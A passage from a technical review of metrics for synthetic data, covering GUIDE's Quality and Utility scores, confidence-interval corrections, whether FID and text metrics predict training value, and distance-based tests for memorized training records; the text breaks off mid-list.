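Many developers already have some real data and want to know whether adding synthetic data would help. TSTR does not answer this, because a model trained on copies of the real data can do well without learning anything new. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, propose a set of scores called GUIDE that separates the two questions. They divide the real data into a first training set, a second training set and a test set, and train the generator on the first. They then train the same kind of classifier on four different datasets and score each one on the test set:

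- a_r is the score after training on the first real set.
- a_g is the score after training on synthetic data alone.
- a_rr is the score after training on both real sets.
- a_rg is the score after training on the first real set plus synthetic data.

Two of the GUIDE scores come from these results:

Quality = a_g / a_r

Utility = (a_rg − a_r) / (a_rr − a_r)

Quality is the ratio form of TSTR. Utility, in this narrow sense, is the gain from adding synthetic records divided by the gain from adding the same number of real ones. If a classifier scores 0.80 at first, 0.84 with more real data and 0.81 with synthetic data added instead, Utility is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. Simionescu and Costa limit both scores to the range from 0 to 1. When extra real data raises the score by 0.001 or less, they report the raw gain from synthetic data, because dividing by so small a gain would make Utility meaningless.

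GUIDE also includes two measures of resemblance. Indistinguishability is based on a classifier two-sample test and, unlike the logistic detection score described earlier, counts accuracy far below 50% as evidence that the datasets differ. Similarity measures how evenly real and synthetic records mix among nearest neighbours within each class.

Simionescu and Costa tested how GUIDE responds to copying, using artificial data with two classes. They replaced a growing share of the synthetic records with exact copies from the first training set. As copying increased, Utility fell consistently and Quality tended to fall, but less consistently. Similarity rose at every level of copying, and maximum mean discrepancy, precision, recall, density and coverage all improved.

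These results are rank correlations, which measure how consistently a score rose or fell, but not by how much. Indistinguishability fell with copying in the main comparison but rose with it in a separate analysis that varied the settings. Utility was also less consistently related to copying when Simionescu and Costa varied the classifier.

Utility would detect the hospital's copying generator, whose records add nothing to the table they came from, but not the omitting generator. Suppose that doubling the real data raises accuracy from 95% to 95.5% for common patients and from 90% to 92% for rare ones, an overall gain of 0.515 points. Adding the omitting generator's records instead helps common patients just as much but rare ones not at all, for an overall gain of 0.495 points. Utility is then 0.495/0.515, or 0.96, because it is also an average over patients.

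Another experiment compared two simple ways of making new records. SMOTE, a long-established method, places a new record on the line between two real records of the same class. Transferred local differences (TLD) takes the difference between two neighbouring records and adds a multiple of it to a third, so the new record can lie beyond the existing ones.

| Task | Method | Quality | Utility | Raw gain |
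|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | SMOTE | 1.000 | 0.409 | 0.014 |
| Two spirals | TLD | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.026 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | SMOTE | 0.983 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | TLD | 0.989 | 0.093 | 0.0029 |

On the spirals, Quality alone would give a developer no reason to prefer TLD, although TLD provided much more of the benefit of real data. The comparison may exaggerate this shortcoming, because the cap at 1 would hide any difference between two methods that both beat the real-trained baseline. On the handwritten digits, the gains are so small that the difference matters little.

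Simionescu and Costa also tested nine image generators on CIFAR10. A small version of StyleGAN2 ranked third on FID, with a Quality of 0.88 and a Utility of 0. A transformer-based diffusion model ranked fourth on FID and had the highest Utility, 0.29. However, six of the nine generators had a Utility of 0, so StyleGAN2's failure to help was not unusual. It was also clear from StyleGAN2's recall of 0.002 that it covered little of the real data. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, only one generator had a Utility above 0, at just 0.02. Because Utility can't fall below 0, these results don't distinguish useless synthetic data from data that makes the model worse.

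GUIDE also sets a pass mark for each score, with an allowance for uncertainty, and only three of 13 molecule generators passed the Utility mark. Simionescu and Costa caution that the allowances in their experiments are approximate and not formal confidence bounds. Their rankings also leave out the variation from retraining a generator, which van Breugel and colleagues found can be considerable.

### The choice of model, task and label

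All of these scores depend on the task. The generator in the earlier surgery example fills the surgery and anaesthetic columns independently, so the accuracy of a model that predicts one from the other falls from 100% to 50%. The same data could still be good for predicting diabetes from blood sugar.

Simionescu and Costa tested an extreme case in which an algorithm labelled artificial records as typical or unusual and a classifier was trained to predict those labels. They then replaced more and more of the synthetic records with duplicates. Quality and Utility stayed at 1.00 throughout, even after every synthetic record had been replaced, because the classifier could still learn the distinction from the duplicates. Indistinguishability fell from 0.24 to 0.

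Hyland and colleagues retrained their generator with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one person's data, and found that the effect depended on the task. Accuracy on the digits fell from 0.975 to 0.77 or less, while performance on the intensive-care tasks remained high. The private generator produced less realistic vital signs with more extreme values, but this may have done little harm because the tasks were to predict extreme values.

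The result also depends on the kind of model. Across Simionescu and Costa's experiments with artificial data, Utility missed its pass mark in 50% of runs with a naive Bayes classifier, 48% with logistic regression and none with nearest neighbours. An evaluator should use the kind of model that people will train on the data, or several kinds if that is unknown.

TSTR scores can also miss a generator's faults when the synthetic data reuses real labels. Hyland and colleagues took the labels for their synthetic patients from real patients, so each event was as common in the synthetic data as in the real data. This is a sensible way to build a training set, but their TSTR scores did not test whether the generator would produce rare events at the right rate by itself.

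### Statistical estimates and false positives

Researchers also use synthetic data to estimate quantities and test hypotheses, such as whether a treatment reduces deaths. Both uses require a reliable measure of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies, and a test at the 5% level should give a false positive in only 5% of studies where there is no effect.

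Standard formulas give misleading results if the researcher treats synthetic records as real ones. An estimate from m synthetic records varies because those records are a random draw from the generator, and also because the generator learned from a random sample of n real people. The standard formula includes only the first source of variation. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, derive a correction that earlier researchers had proposed:

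corrected standard error = usual standard error × √(1 + m/n)

When there are as many synthetic records as real ones, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 1.41. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value about 83% of the time, and the false-positive rate is about 17% instead of 5%. Generating more synthetic records makes the problem worse. With 10,000 real records and a million synthetic ones, the usual standard error is about a tenth of what it should be.

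For an average, such as the mean of the hospital's blood marker, the copying generator behaves exactly as this formula predicts, so its 95% intervals would contain the true mean about 83% of the time. The true mean is 0.05, but the omitting generator's synthetic data has a mean of about 0 with a standard error of 0.01, so only about one in 800 of its intervals would contain the true mean. Yet its TSTR was within 0.4 points of the baseline, because an error of 0.05 in an average hardly affects predictions for individual patients, and predictive accuracy doesn't depend on whether confidence intervals are calculated correctly.

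Decruyenaere and colleagues tested two real generators, synthpop and CTGAN, on US census data. Synthpop models one column at a time with standard statistical methods. CTGAN is a neural network, and they ran it with its default settings. They treated 45,222 people as the whole population, drew samples of 5,000 and made a synthetic dataset of the same size from each. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value over 200 repetitions.

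| Data analysed | Mean age | Mean age, corrected | Effect of age on income | Effect of age on income, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

For mean age, synthpop's 83.5% is almost exactly what theory predicts, because synthpop drew its ages at random from the real ones. The correction works for that estimate but not for the effect of age on income, and it barely helps with CTGAN's estimate of mean age.

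More real data doesn't necessarily solve this. In a simulated medical study, Decruyenaere and colleagues found that the usual standard error for mean age in CTGAN's output was 46% too small with 50 patients in the real data and 79% too small with 5,000. With the larger sample, a 5% test would give a false positive about 68% of the time if the estimates were unbiased and roughly normal.

This happens because neural generators learn by balancing errors to do well on an overall criterion. Errors remain in particular quantities, such as one column's mean, and shrink slowly as the data grows. With real data, quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error, but CTGAN's standard error for the proportion of simulated patients on a therapy would fall by only about 23%.

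Real effects could also be missing from CTGAN's data. In the same simulation, older patients were more likely to die, but CTGAN's data showed almost none of this effect, even with 5,000 patients. Decruyenaere and colleagues had tuned CTGAN on a score that compared only single columns, not the relations between them, which may have contributed. They expect the same problems with diffusion models and language models but did not test them.

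Predictive models can be overconfident for a related reason. Van Breugel and colleagues trained a set of classifiers on one synthetic dataset and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. The classifiers agreed closely, even where a model trained on real data would have answered differently. Classifiers trained on the output of separately trained generators disagreed much more. The overconfidence affected regions with few real records, where rare patients are likely to be.

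If the data holder knows which analysis researchers will run, it can correct the synthetic data for that analysis. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) describes how. To correct a mean, the holder generates about a million synthetic records, compares their mean with that of the real data, and adds the difference to every synthetic value. A similar adjustment works for a regression coefficient. In the paper's simulations, both corrections made the confidence intervals more reliable.

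Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that a data holder who knows the analysis in advance could just run it on the real data and publish the answer. Synthetic data is most attractive when nobody knows what researchers will want to ask, and in that case they see no general way to tell which findings are reliable. The holder can check some analyses on both datasets before release, but good agreement on those rarely guarantees that other analyses will agree.

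Kulynych and colleagues add that no method can guarantee accurate answers to every question and still protect privacy. An attacker who gets accurate enough answers to about as many simple questions as there are people in a dataset can work out a secret yes/no fact about most of those people. They consider the 2020 US census a better model. The Census Bureau chose a limited set of statistics to preserve and added carefully measured noise to protect individuals, so users can be fairly confident in those statistics.

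Researchers who have some real data can use synthetic data more safely. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines the two in a way that keeps the false-positive rate within a stated margin of the target, even when the synthetic data is misleading. When the synthetic data is good, the method detects more real effects than it would with the real data alone. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) estimates a generator's errors from earlier tasks with real answers, such as past survey questions, and allows for errors of that size in a new task. This seems reasonable for a pollster with a long record of similar questions, but a hospital studying a rare disease for the first time would have no earlier tasks.

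## Whether resemblance predicts training value

Training a model on every candidate dataset can take hours or days, while computing many fidelity scores takes minutes. Developers therefore often pick the generator with the best score on FID or another measure of resemblance, and assume its output will also train the best model. Studies that measured both resemblance and training value have found the link is sometimes strong, often weak and occasionally reversed.

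### The classification accuracy score

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tested the assumption on ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same category, trained a standard classifier (ResNet-50) on the generated images, and tested it on real photographs. They called the classifier's accuracy on those photographs the classification accuracy score, which is TSTR applied to labelled images.

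| Training images (256 × 256 pixels) | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| Real, compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 69.9% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 20.75 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.42 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 28.67 | 41.0% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.8% |

BigGAN-deep was one of the best GANs of its time, but a classifier trained on its images lost 30.4 points of accuracy even at the generator's best setting. (The paper's abstract gives the loss as 27.9%, but that is the relative fall in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the classifier's five best guesses.) VQ-VAE-2, a generator of a different type, had a much worse FID but trained a much better classifier. The rebuilt photographs in the second row look nearly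 identical to the originals and train almost as good a classifier, yet their FID is worse than that of BigGAN-deep images that lowered accuracy by 34 points.

Truncation controls how far BigGAN's random inputs may stray from the average. Low values give cleaner but less varied images. Across eight truncation settings, Ravuri and Vinyals report a correlation of only 0.16 between FID and accuracy, but without the highest setting, 2.0, it is about −0.88. That is a strong correlation in the right direction, since a lower FID is better. Between 0.2 and 1.0, FID and accuracy improved together. FID was therefore a fairly good guide to BigGAN's settings, at least until the images became very varied, but a bad guide to the choice between BigGAN and VQ-VAE-2.

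The classification accuracy score also shows which categories a generator gets wrong. Classifiers trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognized none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas in the test set. FID can't easily provide this detail because each category has too few images to estimate FID reliably.

### Variety and texture

Image generators have improved much since 2019, but their images have not always become more useful for training. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They used each model to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, trained classifiers on each model's images, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompt was just the category's name, classifiers trained on newer models' images tended to do worse,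 even though the newer models scored higher on two standard tests of how well an image matches its prompt.

The main reason seems to be a loss of variety. When prompted with a category name, many of the newer models produced similar, attractive pictures. In feature space these had high density and low coverage, meaning they were concentrated in a small part of the range of real photographs. Accuracy rose with coverage and fell with density. A classifier trained on real photographs classified the synthetic images comparatively well, so they scored much better on TRTS than on TSTR.

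Detailed prompts helped, and helped the newer models most. However, Adamkiewicz and colleagues got these prompts by having a language model describe each real training image, so a developer without real images could not do the same. The decline with simple prompts may also be better evidence of how developers should use the newer models than of how good those models are.

Even detailed prompts did little to improve fine texture. Classifiers that could see only patches of 9 × 9 pixels lost much more accuracy from synthetic training than classifiers that saw only the shapes in a scene. Part of this loss comes from the compression step that many image generators use. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the compressor of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on the results, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for a classifier tested on fine detail alone, it fell from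 51.6% to 37.6%.

If synthetic textures are misleading, replacing them could make the images more useful but less realistic. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) replaced the textures by repainting synthetic images in the styles of randomly chosen artworks. They wanted classifiers that still work when a picture is blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, and they wanted to check an earlier claim that a low FID leads to high accuracy.

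On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the synthetic images had an FID of 3.32 before any repainting. Repainting 40% of them raised the FID to 9.55 and gave the highest accuracy on ordinary images. Repainting half raised it to 13.06 and gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images. In a separate comparison, using a training set that mixed real and synthetic images, repainting some of both raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.3% on ordinary images and from 52.0% to 63.7% on corrupted images.

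Siedel and colleagues trained classifiers for TinyImageNet, a harder collection, on synthetic images alone. The classifiers were most accurate on corrupted pictures when every training image had been repainted, even though repainting raised the FID from 17.67 to 39.12. The researchers suggest that the arbitrary textures force a classifier to learn shapes, which the generator reproduces well.

These results show that a lower FID does not always mean better training data. But they come from a deliberate change that happens to be useful for training, and most things that raise FID, such as blur or missing categories, are not useful. The results give little reason to expect that, of two ordinary generators, the one with the higher FID will produce better training data.

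### Adding synthetic data to real data

Having some real data changes which synthetic data is valuable. Ravuri and Vinyals added BigGAN-deep images to the real training set instead of replacing it. The least varied images had trained the worst classifiers by themselves. When added to real data, they were the only ones that helped, improving top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 points. All the other synthetic images made the classifier slightly worse. A likely explanation is that the real photographs already supplied the variety, so the clarity of the added images mattered more.

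Çağlar and Temizel (2026) compared FID, human ratings and training value on satellite images of Türkiye in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*. They trained six kinds of segmentation model on each dataset to label each part of an image as one of seven types of land cover, then averaged the models' F1 scores. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of each land type that the model finds. They also had 88 people rate how realistic individual images looked, from 1 to 5.

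| Training images | FID | Realism rating | F1 on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.09 | 3.54 | 76.5 |
| StyleGAN3 | 16.85 | 3.43 | 73.2 |
| StyleGAN3, subset chosen for diversity | 16.68 | 3.28 | 74.8 |
| U-Net GAN | 72.23 | 2.96 | 54.3 |
| Real + StyleGAN3 | 12.12 | 3.49 | 77.7 |
| Real + U-Net GAN | 21.27 | 3.25 | 77.6 |
| Real + StyleGAN3 + U-Net GAN | 13.19 | 3.31 | 77.2 |

Çağlar and Temizel conclude that neither FID nor human ratings reliably predict training value. They are clearly right about the mixed datasets. The U-Net GAN's images were the worst on every measure when used alone, but adding them to the real images helped about as much as adding StyleGAN3's. All three mixed datasets beat the real data alone, although the real data had by far the best FID.

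For the three synthetic datasets used alone, however, FID gave the correct order. The human ratings did not, because people found the diverse subset less realistic than StyleGAN3's full output, yet the subset trained better models. FID also ordered the test sets correctly when Çağlar and Temizel trained models on real images from Europe and tested them on real images from Europe, California and Nevada, and South Korea. F1 fell from 83.0 to 66.2 and then 58.3 as the FID between training and test images rose from 0.36 to 20.4 and then 41.6. People rated the Korean images, on which F1 was lowest, the most realistic of the three sets.

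FID is particularly weak on satellite images, which have no natural upright position. Rotating the real test images, with slight shifts and changes of scale, raised their FID from 2.09 to 36.51, much worse than the score for StyleGAN3's images. People still recognized the same scene 94% of the time, compared with 97% for unaltered pairs. Developers often rotate images to enlarge a training set.

The hospital example shows that a generator can resemble the real data poorly and still add more training value than one that resembles it closely. Suppose a generator produces only patients with the rare disease, all of them realistic. Its total variation distance from the real data is 0.99, close to the maximum, and its squared Fréchet distance on the blood marker is about 24.5, compared with 0.01 and 0.016 for the generator that omits these patients. But adding 100 of the first generator's records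 to the hospital's real data would double the number of rare patients a model could learn from, while the omitting generator's records would add none.

FID can still be useful when real data is present. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) generated 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion, using 16 settings of one diffusion model. They used each of 16 metrics to select 8,012 images, in the same class proportions as the real data, and trained a classifier on each selection. They scored the classifiers by macro-F2, which averages over the seven classes and penalizes a missed lesion more than a false alarm.

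Images selected using FID gave a macro-F2 of 0.511, compared with 0.475 for images chosen at random and 0.542 for real ones. Selecting by FID also helped when the synthetic images were added to real ones. On a separate test set, the score was 0.515 with real images alone, 0.556 with randomly chosen synthetic images added, and 0.570 with FID-selected images added. All the candidates came from a single generator, and FID also did best within a single generator in the BigGAN experiment.

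But the average hides large differences between classes:

| Lesion | Real training images | F2, chosen by FID | F2, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular lesion | 114 | 0.680 | 0.548 |
| Melanoma | not among the two rarest | 0.373 | 0.326 |
| Dermatofibroma | 92 | 0.137 | 0.156 |

For dermatofibroma, the rarest class, FID did not do measurably better than chance. This is unsurprising because Kumarasinghe and colleagues computed FID over all seven classes together, and dermatofibromas made up only about 1% of the real images.

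Twelve of the metrics scored images one at a time, and eleven of these did worse than random choice. They included sharpness-related scores, similarity to the nearest real image, and similarity to a text description. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the images that score highest individually may be much alike.

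### Metrics for synthetic text

Developers of language models can't use FID on text directly, so they rely on other scores. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a reference language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the reference model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. Text with low perplexity is usually fluent and ordinary, but it can also be repetitive. A correct passage on an unfamiliar subject may have high perplexity.

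Diversity scores apply to a whole collection. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Self-BLEU measures how much each document's wording overlaps with the others, so a lower value means more variety. For embedding diversity, a neural network turns each document into a list of numbers, and the score is usually the average distance between these lists. This can reveal documents that make the same point in different words. MAUVE also uses embeddings, but compares the synthetic collection with a real one.

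Finally, a developer can ask a language model to grade each document, for example on whether it is plausible and fits its label.

Useless training data can score very well on any one of these metrics. One good document repeated 10,000 times would get a top grade from a judge and could have low perplexity. Random strings of words would score very well on distinct-n and self-BLEU. An evaluator who combined a judge with a diversity score would catch both, but might not notice that a whole subject was missing.

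Distinct-n also depends strongly on the size of the collection. Suppose documents have 200 words each and draw on a vocabulary of 20,000. However varied the documents were, distinct-1 could be at most 0.24 for 410 documents and 0.004 for 25,000.

### The amount of data

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, examined several of these scores on patents for assistive technology, such as hearing aids and wheelchairs. The task was to assign each patent any of 64 labels. Six open language models produced synthetic training data by writing new documents for given labels and by paraphrasing real patents. The researchers then added this data to between 165 and 9,566 real patents.

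They measured resemblance by MMD between embeddings, where a higher value means less resemblance. The table shows correlations between MMD and the gain from adding synthetic data, each across 14 combinations of generator and method. The F1 scores are for BERT-for-Patents, one of the classifiers they trained.

| Real patents | Correlation of MMD with gain | F1, real data only | F1, best synthetic data added |
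|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | +0.95 | 0.120 | 0.702 |
| 781 | −0.50 | 0.239 | 0.763 |
| 1,409 | −0.73 | 0.637 | 0.793 |
| 9,566 | −0.05 | 0.876 | 0.883 |

With 165 real patents, the synthetic data that resembled real patents least was the most useful, mostly because there was more of it. The paraphrases were much closer to real patents, with an average MMD of 0.028 against 0.071 for the new documents, but a typical set had only about 410 paraphrases and about 25,000 new documents. The paraphrases also had more varied wording, yet the classifier trained with them scored 0.

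Duplicating the 165 real patents to match the size of the augmented dataset raised F1 from 0.120 to 0.678, nearly as high as the best synthetic data. The likely reason is that the classifier made at most ten passes through the data in batches of 16, so with 165 patents it had only about 110 updates to learn 64 labels. Much of the synthetic data's apparent value therefore came from extra training updates.

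With more real patents, both methods produced enough text, and closer resemblance went with larger gains, as one would expect. But the evidence is not very strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.50 runs from about −0.81 to 0.04 if the 14 combinations are treated as independent. The choice of combination also made little difference with 781 real patents, where all 14 scored between 0.733 and 0.763. With 9,566, there was hardly any gain to predict.

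The mix of real and synthetic data mattered more than any fidelity score. In the 165-patent case, Yousefiramandi and Cooney held the total size constant and varied the share of synthetic documents. A mix with 20–30% real patents (duplicated as needed) had the highest F1, 0.704, while synthetic documents alone scored 0.290.

Language-model judges did not predict training value well either. Yousefiramandi and Cooney had a judge grade 16,000 synthetic documents, and the average grade had a correlation of only 0.24 with the classifier's F1. The correlation was 0.13 for grades of technical plausibility and 0.58 for grades of whether a document fitted its labels. The 0.58 may partly reflect quantity, because the judge gave higher label grades to the new documents, which were also far more numerous. MAUVE was below 0.03 for every dataset, so it could not distinguish good datasets from bad.

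They also tried to make the new documents more diverse by giving one generator example patents that were as far apart as possible in embedding space. This version had the highest F1, 0.702, but the best ordinary version scored 0.695. That difference is well within the variation between training runs.

Training value also depended on the task. Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that the synthetic documents that improved classification made patent search worse. Adding them to the searchable collection lowered a standard score for the quality of the top ten results by 25–37%. The search test counted patents as relevant if they shared enough labels, which only roughly approximates what patent examiners look for. The study trained classifiers and search models, so it does not show how well judges and diversity scores predict the value of text for pretraining a general language model.

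### Wide and narrow ranges of quality

A metric can predict training value well across a wide range of datasets and still be of little help in choosing among similar ones. Suppose the correlation between a metric and training value is r over a wide range. If the spread of the metric's scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, and the noise stays the same, a linear relationship gives a new correlation of

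r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.9 and u = ¼, the correlation falls to 0.46. It falls because the differences between the datasets are now small compared with the metric's errors, which have not grown.

Studies probably disagree partly because some compare datasets that differ widely in quality and others compare datasets that are nearly equal. FID correctly ranked satellite datasets whose F1 ranged from 54 to 75, but it did not help rank mixtures that scored between 77.2 and 77.7. The judge's average label grades for the six patent generators all lay between 4.27 and 4.42 on a five-point scale, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. Developers often have to choose between generators of similar quality, because they have usually discarded the obviously bad ones before they compare scores.

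A narrow range of scores can't fully explain the mismatch between FID and accuracy. VQ-VAE-2 and BigGAN-deep were far apart on both measures, and the model with the better FID had the lower accuracy.

### Metrics fitted to training results

A combination of metrics might predict training value even if no single metric does. *SDQM* (Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Synthetic Dataset Quality Metric (SDQM) for object detection, the task of finding objects in an image and drawing a box around each. The metric combines measures of pixel brightness, the sizes and positions of objects, α-precision, β-recall, and how easily a classifier separates real from synthetic images. A random forest, a statistical model trained on examples, uses these measures to predict a detector's accuracy on real images.

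The examples came from three collections of simulated and real images of aircraft, metal parts and vehicles. Zenith and colleagues selected hundreds of subsets of varying quality and trained a YOLO11n detector on each. SDQM had a correlation of 0.87 with the detector's accuracy on subsets not used to train the random forest. The correlations for single metrics were 0.59 for β-recall, 0.57 for MAUVE and 0.45 for α-precision.

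This is the best result for any metric discussed here, but it is not really evidence that resemblance predicts training value, because SDQM is to a considerable extent using one short training run to predict another. One of its most important inputs comes from training YOLO11n on the synthetic data for ten rounds, with part of the network frozen, and testing it on real data. The accuracy that SDQM predicts also comes from training YOLO11n for ten rounds and testing it on real data.

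The wide range of quality also helped, since the detectors' accuracy scores ran from 0.06 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the datasets, was lower, at 0.68. The held-back subsets came from the same three collections as the rest, so the result does not show how well SDQM would work on a new collection.

A short training run is still a sensible shortcut. Zenith and colleagues report that SDQM took about six minutes on one dataset, while training a detector for 500 rounds took over 11 hours. They did not test whether SDQM predicts the results of such long runs, which a developer would want to know.

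*Reducing Instability in Synthetic Data Evaluation with a Super-Metric in MalDataGen* (da Silva, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) tested ten generators on five tabular datasets of Android apps, used to train malware detectors. The correlation between a single fidelity metric and the detectors' performance was often positive for one generator and negative for another. The correlation for a weighted combination of eight metrics varied less and kept the same sign throughout. However, da Silva and colleagues chose the weights separately for each dataset to maximize this correlation, which accounts for some of the improvement. Using the combination on a new dataset would therefore require training detectors on that dataset first. For ordinary metrics on tables, the link with training value seems moderate at best, as Hudovernik and colleagues found for how easily synthetic data can be told from real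 data.

Kumarasinghe and colleagues tested a fitted combination of metrics on data not used in the fitting. They weighted 15 of their metrics separately for each type of skin lesion, according to how well each metric had chosen training images for that type. They trained 193 classifiers to set these weights. Adding the images chosen by the combination to real ones gave a macro-F2 between 0.584 and 0.587 on the separate test set, compared with 0.570 for the images chosen by FID. When they repeated the whole procedure with ResNet-50, a different kind of classifier, the combination did not improve on FID.

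## Copying of training records and the metrics meant to find it

Synthetic data can reveal training records through exact copies, near copies, or a single detail that only one person in the data has. A near copy might be a record with one blood test result rounded, or a photograph flipped left to right. An identifying detail, such as an unusual birthplace, can appear in a synthetic record that otherwise resembles nobody. If a table made from a cancer register contains a birthplace that only one local resident has, the neighbours learn that this person was on the register. Most tests look for copies rather than such details because copies are easy to define and quick to count.

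### Why copies score well

About 63% of the training records appear in the copying generator's output, because the chance that 10,000 random draws all miss a given record is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. This output is a bootstrap sample, and bootstrap samples behave much like fresh samples from the population, so they score well on fidelity metrics, as the copying generator did on the blood marker. Simionescu and Costa found that most fidelity metrics improved as they replaced synthetic records with copies of training records.

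TSTR doesn't reveal the copying either. A model trained on the output learns from the records of about 6,300 real patients, and for many tasks it will be nearly as good as one trained on all 10,000.

FID rewards copying too, and people have exploited this. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe a public competition to generate pictures of dogs, in which 924 teams made 11,192 submissions. Teams trained on 20,579 real photographs, and each submission had to produce 10,000 images. The organizers expected some teams to reproduce training images, so they multiplied the FID by a penalty:

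penalty = 1/s if s < τ, and 1 otherwise

Here s is the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image in a neural network's feature space, and τ is a threshold. A submission with an s of 0.05 would have its FID multiplied by 20 if 0.05 was below τ.

The organizers also read the code behind the top 1,000 submissions. Some teams had submitted the training photographs unchanged, or cropped and blended versions of them. Others had compressed and rebuilt the photographs, which changed them just enough to avoid the penalty. The most elaborate method was a GAN built to memorize the training images. Its discriminator learned only to recognize them, and its generator then learned to turn each input into one of them. This GAN had code much like an ordinary GAN's, and its scores were among the best until the organizers banned it.

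Legitimate submissions showed a similar pattern. Across 500 of them, the correlation between FID and distance to the training images was above 0.95, so models with better FIDs tended to produce images closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that unintentional memorization is common. But a model that generates more realistic dogs gets closer to all real dogs, including ones it never trained on, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. They reply that it stayed high among the top 100 submissions, which people could barely tell apart in quality. Comparing distances to the training photographs with distances to held-out photographs would have been a more direct test.

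Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) compared training images with held-out ones in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*. For each real photograph of a face, they searched for the generator input whose output came closest to it, then measured how much the two still differed. A generator that has memorized its training data should reproduce those photographs more accurately than unseen ones.

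Webster and colleagues found memorization in generators trained with GLO, a method that assigns each training image its own fixed input. With 128 training images, the median error was 97% lower on training photographs than on held-out ones. The gap was 18% with 8,192 images and no longer statistically significant with 26,000. FID did not detect the memorization in any of these generators. The researchers detected no memorization in ordinary GANs trained on 26,000 faces, but they could not get GANs to work on the very small training sets where memorization would be most likely.

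### Distance to closest record

For tables, the usual tests measure how close synthetic records come to training records. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, define the three most common measures:

- DCR, the distance from a synthetic record to its nearest training record, usually combines the Euclidean distance over the numerical columns with the number of categorical columns that differ.
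- The nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) is that distance divided by the distance to the second-nearest training record. A ratio near 0 means that the synthetic record is unusually close to one particular person.
- The identical match share (IMS) is the number of synthetic records that exactly match a training record.

To turn these measures into a pass rule, the evaluator also computes them for held-out real records. The synthetic data passes if its 5th percentiles of DCR and NNDR are at least as high as those of the held-out data, and it has no more identical matches than the held-out data. The reasoning is that a synthetic patient should be about as far from the training patients as another real patient would be. Companies that sell synthetic data have used combinations of these tests to support their privacy claims.

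The copying generator fails all three tests, assuming no two real patients have identical records. The omitting generator does about as well as a fresh real sample would, but even a fresh real sample passes the DCR test only about half the time. This is because two samples from the same distribution are equally likely to have the lower 5th percentile, and the rule has no margin for chance differences.

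A generator that copies training records can also pass the DCR test if its other records are inaccurate. Suppose a generator copies the records of all 100 rare patients in the hospital's training data, changing one decimal place in each, and invents the other 9,900 records. The synthetic data has no identical matches. Let r be the 5th percentile of DCR for the held-out records. The synthetic data fails the DCR test if more than 500 of its 10,000 records lie within r of a training record. All 100 near copies do. If the invented records are as close to the training data as real ones are, 5% of them, or 495, also lie within r, so the total is 595 and the data fails. But if the invented records are slightly unrealistic and only 4% of them, or 396, lie that close, the total is 496 and the data passes, even though it contains a near copy of every rare patient's record.

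Most generators seem inaccurate enough for this to matter. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) used another version of the test, which measures the share of training records that are closer to a synthetic record than to any held-out one. A perfect generator would score about 50%, and copying would raise the score. On the Adult census table, CTGAN scored 12.5% and the diffusion model TabDDPM scored 0.5%. Their synthetic records were so far from real ones that the test could have missed a fair amount of copying.

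The distance ratio can also miss copies of duplicated records. If the training data contains two nearly identical records, a near copy of one is about equally close to both, so its ratio is far from 0 and looks safe. Yet Stein and colleagues note that duplicated images are among those that generators are most likely to memorize.

### Authenticity and data-copying scores

Authenticity, the third score that Alaa and colleagues proposed alongside α-precision and β-recall, uses the spacing of the training data instead of a held-out set. For each synthetic record, the evaluator:

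1. finds the nearest training record;
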